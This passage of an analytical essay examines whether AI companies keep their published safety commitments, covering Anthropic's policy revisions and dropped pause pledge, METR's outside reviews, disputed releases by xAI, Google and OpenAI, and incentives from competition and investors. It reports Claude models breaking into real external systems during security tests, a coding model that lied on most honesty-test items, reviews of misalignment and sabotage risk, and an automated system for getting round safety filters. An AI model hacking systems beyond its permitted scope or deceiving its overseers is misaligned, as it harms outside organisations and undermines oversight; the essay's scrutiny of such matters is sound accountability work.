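The company states in version 2.2 that all its current models were still at level 2, so the switch came between 14 and 31 May, and the gap was at most 17 days. If the revision had been equally likely to fall on any day in the year before the switch, the chance that it would fall in the last 17 days would be 17/365, or about 4.7 per cent.

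That figure depends heavily on the choice of period. Anthropic revised the policy three times in the 620 days between the first version and the end of May 2025, and any of those revisions would have looked suspicious if it had come just before the switch. The chance that at least one of three random dates falls in the last 17 days is

1 − (603/620)³ ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. If we start counting only on 31 March, when version 2.1 took effect, the chance is 17/61, or about 28 per cent. None of these periods is obviously the right one.

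A more basic problem is that honest corrections also tend to come when people are about to apply a rule, because that is when they read it most carefully and discover that a clause is ambiguous or covers something nobody intended. Karnofsky reports this kind of confusion at Anthropic, where some people believed that level 3 security had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others believed it didn't.

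The useful comparison is between an honest correction and a convenient one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of honest corrections and 80 per cent of convenient ones come in the last 17 days before a rule applies. If a change came in that period, someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance that it was convenient at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent, so the date is only weak evidence.

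The reasons are more informative than the date. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at level 3 comes from many people using an unguarded model, that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. It added that the danger from automated AI research mostly doesn't depend on theft. These arguments are sensible, but Anthropic cited no new discovery and could have made them six weeks earlier in version 2.1.

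Karnofsky's recollections also suggest that Anthropic retreated by removing a requirement it was likely to miss. He thinks stopping sophisticated insiders would have been an unrealistic goal in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard even without one of its main new security measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The retreat was minor, Anthropic recorded it openly, and there was a respectable argument for it. An internal memo making the same argument, dated months before the change, would be good evidence for the more innocent explanation.

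### Fulfil the promise or withdraw it

When a company has made a promise it doesn't expect to keep, its critics must decide whether to call for it to withdraw the promise or insist that it keep it. Bellah faced a similar choice over America's founding documents, and sided with Weld, who wanted them fulfilled, against Garrison, who wanted them rejected. He thought that even the limited, mostly negative liberty they protected was indispensable for achieving anything fuller, and that if Americans gave up the external covenant altogether, they would have to throw off a despotism instead of renewing a republic.

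Williams and Freund, in their assessment for the research centre GovAI, take a view closer to Garrison's. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but it improved as they studied the details. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused when the protections weren't ready, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why and added other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about limits is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

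The comparison with Garrison is imperfect. He rejected the documents because the country's conduct fell so far below its professed ideals, and he wanted better conduct, whereas Anthropic replaced a demanding promise with one that it could keep. Still, GovAI's researchers share Garrison's worry that a promise nobody keeps makes an institution look better than it is.

Following Weld's course could seriously harm Anthropic. Karnofsky believes that protecting models from state-backed thieves on the expected timetable would require a pause, potentially of years, or something with a similar effect. He expects competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity and most people would think Anthropic deluded. If he is right, the company would give up its position and the world would gain little safety. If Anthropic left the pledge in place and then failed to pause, the people relying on it would have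 been better off knowing the truth. Unlike Weld, Anthropic's critics were appealing to a text that the company's board could amend.

Withdrawing the pledge also has drawbacks, mostly for people outside the boardroom. Employees who object to a launch can no longer point to a promise to stop. Williams and Freund fear that other companies may follow Anthropic's example and weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust the new commitments when the company has withdrawn the old one. Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

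How much Anthropic gave up by withdrawing the pledge depends on whether the pledge still had any force in February 2026. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and on that view an honest withdrawal lost fairly little. But Karnofsky complained of enormous pressure to find that the models fell below the thresholds, and nobody would have felt that pressure if everyone at the company had expected to ignore the pledge. Weld's side can reasonably say that Anthropic gave up a promise its staff still took seriously. Karnofsky would reply that the promise put pressure on the people who measured the danger, where it could do the most harm.

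## Checking whether conduct follows the text

Nobody can learn from the policy whether people at Anthropic still felt bound by the pause pledge. Companies publish their promises but do most of the promised work in private, so comparing a promise with conduct is much harder than comparing two documents. How much an outsider can check depends mainly on the kind of promise.

A promise to publish by a certain date is the easiest kind to check. Anthropic's first Risk Report dates from February 2026 and its second from 14 August, near the end of the promised interval. Anyone can confirm this, but fewer people will check the contents of the second report, which is 186 pages long according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is.

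Outsiders can only partly check whether a company has kept a promise to test a model before release. Companies usually describe the tests in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, but readers can't see whether staff tested the final version or how hard they tried to get it to show dangerous abilities. Outsiders may catch a misleading result by running their own tests, but only after the model is public.

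Outsiders mostly can't see whether a company is keeping its promises about security and resources. A weak defence against theft looks the same to them as a strong one until somebody steals something. Computing power is just as hard to observe. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team over four years. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, how much the team received, and when the rest was due. Even a very low share in the first year wouldn't have proved a breach, since the company could have planned to catch up later. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

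A company's managers know which promises people can check and have more reason to keep those. This biases any general impression of the company, so a good record on publishing reports is only weak evidence of a good record on security.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest check of this kind. It scores the fifteen companies that signed eight voluntary commitments in 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking, as well as Apple, which joined in 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company gets a point if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 show that it meets the indicator. Leaks, press reports and other people's analyses do not count.

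Two members of the team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6 per cent, but they would have agreed about half the time by chance if both gave points about as often as the final scores did. That puts Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, at roughly 0.5. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

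The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3, and Apple came last with 13.3. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure fits the individual scores.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4 per cent.

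A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and describing defences in detail can help a thief. So what we can infer from a zero depends on whether a company that had kept the promise would have said so publicly. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so a company that publishes nothing about one probably doesn't have one. But we can infer very little from a zero for catching disloyal employees, because a company with a good programme might well keep quiet about it.

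A score can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. The companies scored best on watermarking, at 92.2 per cent, partly because half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even where the company undermined it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. This was a reasonable way to treat all the companies alike, given how vague the commitment was. But the score therefore measures documented effort, and a company could get full marks for a promise that it abandoned whenever keeping it became expensive.

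The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they may have reported this anyway because it helps sell the models. To identify an effect, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed. Partly for this reason, the paper recommends that companies report within six months on what they have done about each commitment.

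Another way to get evidence is to ask companies for it. For its winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) sent companies the same questions as in the previous edition and told them it planned to publish their answers in full. A company can still give a misleading answer or none, but a published answer gives employees a specific claim to contradict and can embarrass the company if an incident later shows it was false.

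### Three disputed releases

Scores are too coarse to show what happened at a particular launch. That requires the text of the commitment, a record of what the company did, and the company's reply. The Midas Project has collected several cases, and Gallagher describes three in which a company released a model that seemed to be covered by a rule it still published.

The simplest case involves xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. The company replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was meant for coding.

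As Gallagher presents it, the rule had no exception for coding models, and xAI could easily have written one into a document that was a week old. Such an exception wouldn't be absurd, since programmers seldom ask a coding model for its sincere opinions, but Gallagher argues that dishonesty is more dangerous in a model that acts with some independence, as coding models increasingly do. Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49 per cent. We can't tell from the score alone whether xAI had started to take the threshold seriously or had worked on the score until the model just passed.

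Google's case is about whether an update required new evaluations. In its framework, the company promises them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later said that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations", but did not publish them. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

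If Google did run the additional tests before the launch, it may have kept the promise as written, because promising to evaluate a model is different from promising to publish the results. But Google first said that no new tests were necessary, which is hard to reconcile with so large a jump in performance. An outsider can record that the explanation changed, but would need access to Google's records to find out what staff tested and when.

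The best documented of the three is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having a High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required special safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. Such safeguards are protections in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. If the allegation is true, the company might also have broken California's new law.

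OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had clarified this in the report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

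The reply depends on two claims, one about the text and one about the model. Several critics who read the framework, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text wasn't ambiguous at all. As for the model, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the new model as able to take on "long-running tasks" while a person steers it, which isn't quite the same as working alone.

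OpenAI was unsure what its rule meant and how to measure the ability in question, and it resolved both doubts in favour of the launch. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. On that principle, OpenAI should have applied the safeguards. In its defence, OpenAI published its interpretation at the time of the release, so critics could start arguing within days. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

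All three companies said the rule didn't cover the model in question, and none claimed a right to ignore it. Any one of these replies may be correct, so it matters whether the same company finds another exception at its next launch. These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the Midas Project looks for violations and has no reason to list the launches where companies followed their rules.

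Disputes like these also need a definite clause to argue about. Gallagher writes that Anthropic's framework for complying with California's law sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding protections to them. A critic would struggle to find a breach of such a document, whatever the company did.

### Letting outsiders see more

A company can show a few outsiders some of what it keeps from the public. METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk several times in 2026, with different access each time. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It saw the draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed with the conclusion but thought the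 report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

The October review is the most instructive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

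Some of the examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that redactions leave the overall picture unchanged. In other cases, a company might withhold something that would improve its reputation, such as the details of a good defence.

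The reviewers' reasoning also matters for judging commitments. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, it is low for now, whether or not the company keeps its promises. METR had less confidence in the safeguards and monitoring, which Anthropic does control.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Since the published review is quite critical, the veto evidently didn't suppress criticism this time. But if a company can block publication, the public sees only the reviews it allowed and can't tell how many it blocked.

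The terms have since changed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, and to let them check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, which would be a wider task than reviewing an argument about risk. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, says that the METR team has six people and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

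The first results came in November and concerned the speed of AI research at Anthropic. The policy's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

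The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Karnofsky had felt pressure in this situation to find that the models fell short of the threshold, but an outside body could at least publish a different reading of the same evidence.

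METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of what the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gap is, but they still have to take METR's word for how the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

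Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw. Anthropic's own rule for compulsory reviews excludes people with a financial interest in the company, a criterion that doesn't cover friendship.

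METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could end the arrangement over an unwelcome finding, and METR knows it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The access is therefore most convincing when the findings do little harm to the company, and nobody has yet seen it tested by a finding that would delay an important model.

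Preparing for an inspection can also uncover problems before the inspector has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

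The record should also include what a company tells governments about such events. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence of misaligned goals, a position it later walked back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces nine complaints by Calvin, including one about this statement, alongside Amodei's long reply. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

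### What Anthropic reports about itself

Some lapses would probably stay unknown if companies didn't report them. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. As ai.rud.is recounts, the company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated the risk as low. The same report discusses agents that had access to sensitive resources while running without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the company credit for such disclosures, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst ones.

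An unnoticed gap is different from a shell because the staff responsible presumably believed the filters worked, so the promise still influenced them, although for eleven months it protected people less well than the staff thought. The immediate danger to the public is the same either way. The important evidence of whether a commitment has decayed is what happened after the discovery, and Anthropic published an unflattering fact that no outsider was likely to find. A company that never reports such gaps may not be looking for them.

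Anthropic also keeps a public archive of Frontier Safety Roadmap goals that it has completed, changed or dropped. The goals aren't binding, but they have dates, and few companies make it so easy to compare a plan with its outcome. The table summarises Anthropic's *Previous goals*.

| Goal | Original target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; in May the company decided against a follow-up goal |
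| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April; part of one moved from 15 May to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Considered complete as of 8 July |
| Systematically check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than the public bounty programme does | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

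By Anthropic's account, the last of these is a clear success. The company built an automated system for finding ways around its filters against biological weapons and compared it with the best human submissions to its bounty programme. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system won in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Outsiders can verify that Anthropic announced this ahead of schedule, but they can't yet verify the result, which the company assessed itself and plans to describe in more detail later.

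The postponed security work shows why the reason for a delay matters. Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic announced that it was moving people to another security goal that it thought would bring larger benefits. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, though it had given less attention to physical security controls than originally planned. The delay looks more like a change of priorities than an excuse.

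The retired goal is less satisfactory. Anthropic had said it would check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and thoroughly test its methods for detecting misaligned models. It started the checks but stopped running them routinely because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also tested its methods, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

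Anthropic promised not to lower goals merely because it can't reach them. Ending the routine checks didn't break that promise, since Anthropic cited something it had learned as the reason. But a check that finds nothing may be either redundant or bad at finding conflicts. Anthropic could tell which by planting known conflicts in the data and counting how many the check caught, but the archive mentions no such trial. It also gives no reason for the incomplete testing.

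Even this archive depends on Anthropic reporting honestly on its own work. One safeguard is that all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted Roadmap, so many people could notice if Anthropic claimed to have finished something it had barely begun.

### What staff can tell outsiders

Those employees are also the best source on the internal covenant. Outsiders have resignation statements, open letters and occasional interviews in place of the Puritans' accounts of conversion.

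Staff can report facts that no document would reveal. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The second remark is more useful as evidence because it bears directly on the 20 per cent promise, and Leike was in a position to know how much computing power his team got. It doesn't prove a breach, since he gave no figures and the four years had barely begun. But together with the closure of the team that month, it gives outsiders good reason to doubt that OpenAI was on course to keep the promise.

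The first remark is a judgment about the whole company, and other well-informed people could disagree with it. Leike had lost an argument with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. Neither fact makes him wrong, but a careful reader would still give most weight to the parts of such a statement that describe a particular event, because a colleague or a document could contradict them.

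Selection distorts this evidence in both directions. People who leave in protest write about it, while those who leave for a better salary usually don't, so public statements exaggerate the share of departures that concern safety. Those who stay tend to be the least concerned, and most of them own shares whose value depends on the company's success. It helps to compare the rate at which safety staff leave with the rate for other staff, because a company that has doubled in size will have more resignations of every kind.

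The problem remains even when many people sign. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Some signed out of loyalty, and the board had explained itself badly. But a planned sale of employees' shares was also at stake, and it can't have been easy to be one of the few who refused. The letter shows that nearly everyone was willing to side publicly with Altman, but it is very weak evidence of what they thought of the company's safety commitments.

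Contracts can distort the evidence further. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI released former employees from these terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, had expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. That makes it more credible that he believes his criticism, though he could still be wrong about the company.

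Such agreements also make silence less informative, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 30 people leave a company's safety teams. If the company keeps its commitments, each has a 2 per cent chance of publicly accusing it of breaking them, and if it doesn't, each has a 20 per cent chance. The chance that nobody speaks is then

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55 if the company keeps its commitments, and

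0.80³⁰ ≈ 0.001 if it doesn't.

Silence would be about 440 times as likely at the company that keeps its word, so it would be very strong evidence that a company does so. If a non-disparagement agreement cuts both chances of complaining to a fifth, to 0.4 and 4 per cent, the probabilities of silence become 0.89 and 0.29, and silence is only about three times as likely at the company that keeps its word. The calculation treats the 30 decisions as independent, which they aren't, since colleagues influence one another. But an outsider still has to know what people have signed before concluding anything from their silence.

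In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Six of the signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This suggests that at least some current staff still thought criticism would be risky after the company had dropped the terms.

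In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches anonymously and not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. California's law now also requires the largest developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. Outsiders can check that such a channel exists, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. No reports could mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel, and a rise could reflect either more breaches or more trust. It would be more useful for companies to publish the outcomes of reports, such as how many they upheld, how long that took, and whether any changed a launch date.

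## Was it commercial pressure? Rival causes and costly decisions

Bellah blamed success for emptying the American covenant. To apply that part of his thesis to an AI company, someone would have to show that commercial success or pressure caused a promise to weaken, not just that the promise weakened while the company grew richer. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes the second kind of comparison, noting that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made its pause pledge in 2023. By the spring of 2026, when the pledge was gone, the company was worth $380 billion, according to *Two Anthropics*. But its models had also become far more capable, and Washington had lost much of its interest in regulation. With only two dates to compare, either of those changes could explain the loss of the pledge as well as the higher valuation does.

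### Five possible causes

A better approach is to ask what each possible cause would lead us to expect.

| Cause | Clauses most likely to weaken | When | At which companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Those that delay training or release | When a rival draws level or launches first | All the leading companies, especially any that are losing ground |
| Investors | Those that limit revenue or growth | Around funding rounds and share sales | Companies that need outside money and give investors votes |
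| Government demands | Those that restrict what officials want to do with the models | After a threat or a contract dispute | Companies with government customers |
| New knowledge | Those that a test or an incident has shown to be badly designed | Soon after the discovery | Any company that has learned the same thing |
| Law replacing promises | Those that duplicate a legal duty | Around the date the law takes effect | Companies the law covers |

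These causes overlap, since investors fund the race between companies, and a company may find a promise impractical because of what its competitors do. Still, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite fits some of them better than others.

Of the rival causes, government demands fit worst. In the month it gave up the pause pledge, Anthropic was refusing the Trump administration's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose. That dispute was about limits on use, which Anthropic kept, and the pledge wasn't part of it. Governments can also push a company towards caution. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) recounts that in June the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models, after the company had spent months warning the public about AI.

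The timing fits the legal explanation, because California's law took effect the month before the rewrite. But the law requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, not to pause, so no legal duty replaced the pledge. Lawyers may have worried that a court could hold an unconditional promise against the company. If so, the law indirectly encouraged the company to drop a safety commitment.

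Anthropic presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience. Some of that experience was real, but it doesn't explain why the clause that could have stopped a training run became weaker while the duties to publish became stronger. Competition does explain it, because writing a report takes a lot of staff time but doesn't let a rival get ahead, as stopping a training run could.

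Competition can't fully explain companies' safety decisions either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind face much the same rivals, yet in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. Similarities between companies are also hard to interpret. *Two Anthropics* points out that rivals may have frameworks like Anthropic's because all the companies face the same regulators, not because Anthropic set an example.

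### How a race can defeat good intentions

Competition can weaken promises even if everyone in charge would prefer a slower industry. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

| | **B holds back** | **B goes ahead** |
|---|---|---|
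| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Companies A and B would both rather hold back together, for 6 each, than go ahead together, for 3 each. But if B holds back, A gets 8 by going ahead and only 6 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 3 by going ahead too and only 1 by holding back. Going ahead is better for A in both cases, and B can reason the same way, so both go ahead and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

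A pledge by one company doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A has promised to wait and would lose 3 points in trust by breaking the promise. Going ahead would then bring A only 5 if B waits and 0 if B goes ahead, so A waits. B has promised nothing and goes ahead, which leaves A with 1 and B with 8. This is roughly Anthropic's case against unilateral commitments. If a law imposed the same penalty on both companies, both would wait and each would get 6.

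Companies face this choice again with each new model, which gives them another way out. Suppose each waits for as long as the other does, but goes ahead every time once the other has broken the arrangement. If p is the chance of another round, a company that always waits can expect a total of

6 / (1 − p)

and one that breaks the arrangement can expect

8 + 3p / (1 − p).

Waiting is at least as good if p is 0.4 or higher. So cooperation can survive without a law, provided each company can see what the other is doing and expects the race to continue. It becomes fragile when executives think the next model might settle the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reasons similarly. The commenter doesn't expect Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to announce a fake pause unless superintelligence is less than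 a few months away, because until then the company would lose trust for very little gain.

The table leaves out nearly everyone who could be harmed, since most people work for neither company. It also treats the numbers as fixed, although companies can try to change them. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because a competitor would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances, which presumably includes campaigning hard for a rule that binds everyone.

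Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way to change the numbers, which he calls the race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the table, this acts as a reward for waiting. If recruits, customers and investors together gave a company more than 2 extra points for holding back, it would hold back whatever its rival did, even without conviction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, and that even the "top" is woefully inadequate.

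Another omission is that a company may think it would handle the technology more safely than its competitors. RogerDearnaley, another of the LessWrong commenters, gives the example of someone who thinks that things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if their own company gets there first, but only 60 per cent if another does. That person would see stopping as a mistake unless other companies were likely enough to follow. If a general slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, stopping first would be the better choice once the chance of the others following exceeded about 57 per cent, because 0.57 × 95 + 0.43 × 60 is about 80. Anthropic's leaders evidently think that chance is much lower, and they may be right. But people also tend to overrate their own carefulness, and lowering the 80 per cent even slightly strengthens the case for stopping.

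### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors might push a company to go ahead even if it had no close rival. In October 2026 Anthropic had to describe its obligations to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue over material false statements or omissions in the filing, so executives have more reason to choose their words carefully there than in a blog post.

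Anthropic says only that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It doesn't say on the cover which of these comes first when they conflict. A board could probably claim to have struck the right balance whether it delayed a model or released it.

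The voting rules are more informative. Before the listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that Anthropic would have to either put shareholders ahead of its mission or adopt a dual-class structure, which gives some shares more votes than others. Anthropic created several classes of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't elect a board that promises faster releases, which counts against the simplest version of the investor explanation.

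Money can still influence decisions without votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. It would owe most of that money even during a pause, so each new contract makes future pauses more expensive. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers what could make a listed company put off its next training run, and finds only one remaining candidate, a board that answers to something other than the share price. But Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the final say may belong to people who own a lot of shares.

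The filing also contains very unusual warnings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment as they get better at concealing their behaviour. It adds that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

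These warnings are weaker evidence of conviction than they look. An investor can sue over a danger the company left out but has a much weaker case if the company mentioned it, so lawyers tend to include everything. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. That is mostly because the filing is meant to inform investors, but the complaint is still a good argument for requiring a second document that covers those other risks.

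Mowshowitz's impression is that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The second is more interesting, because a company that expected to make large sacrifices would have good reason to warn its investors prominently. He also thinks the filing makes clear that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own. He says the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Someone who had read only the filing would not have predicted what Anthropic announced five weeks later.

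### Calvin's list and Amodei's

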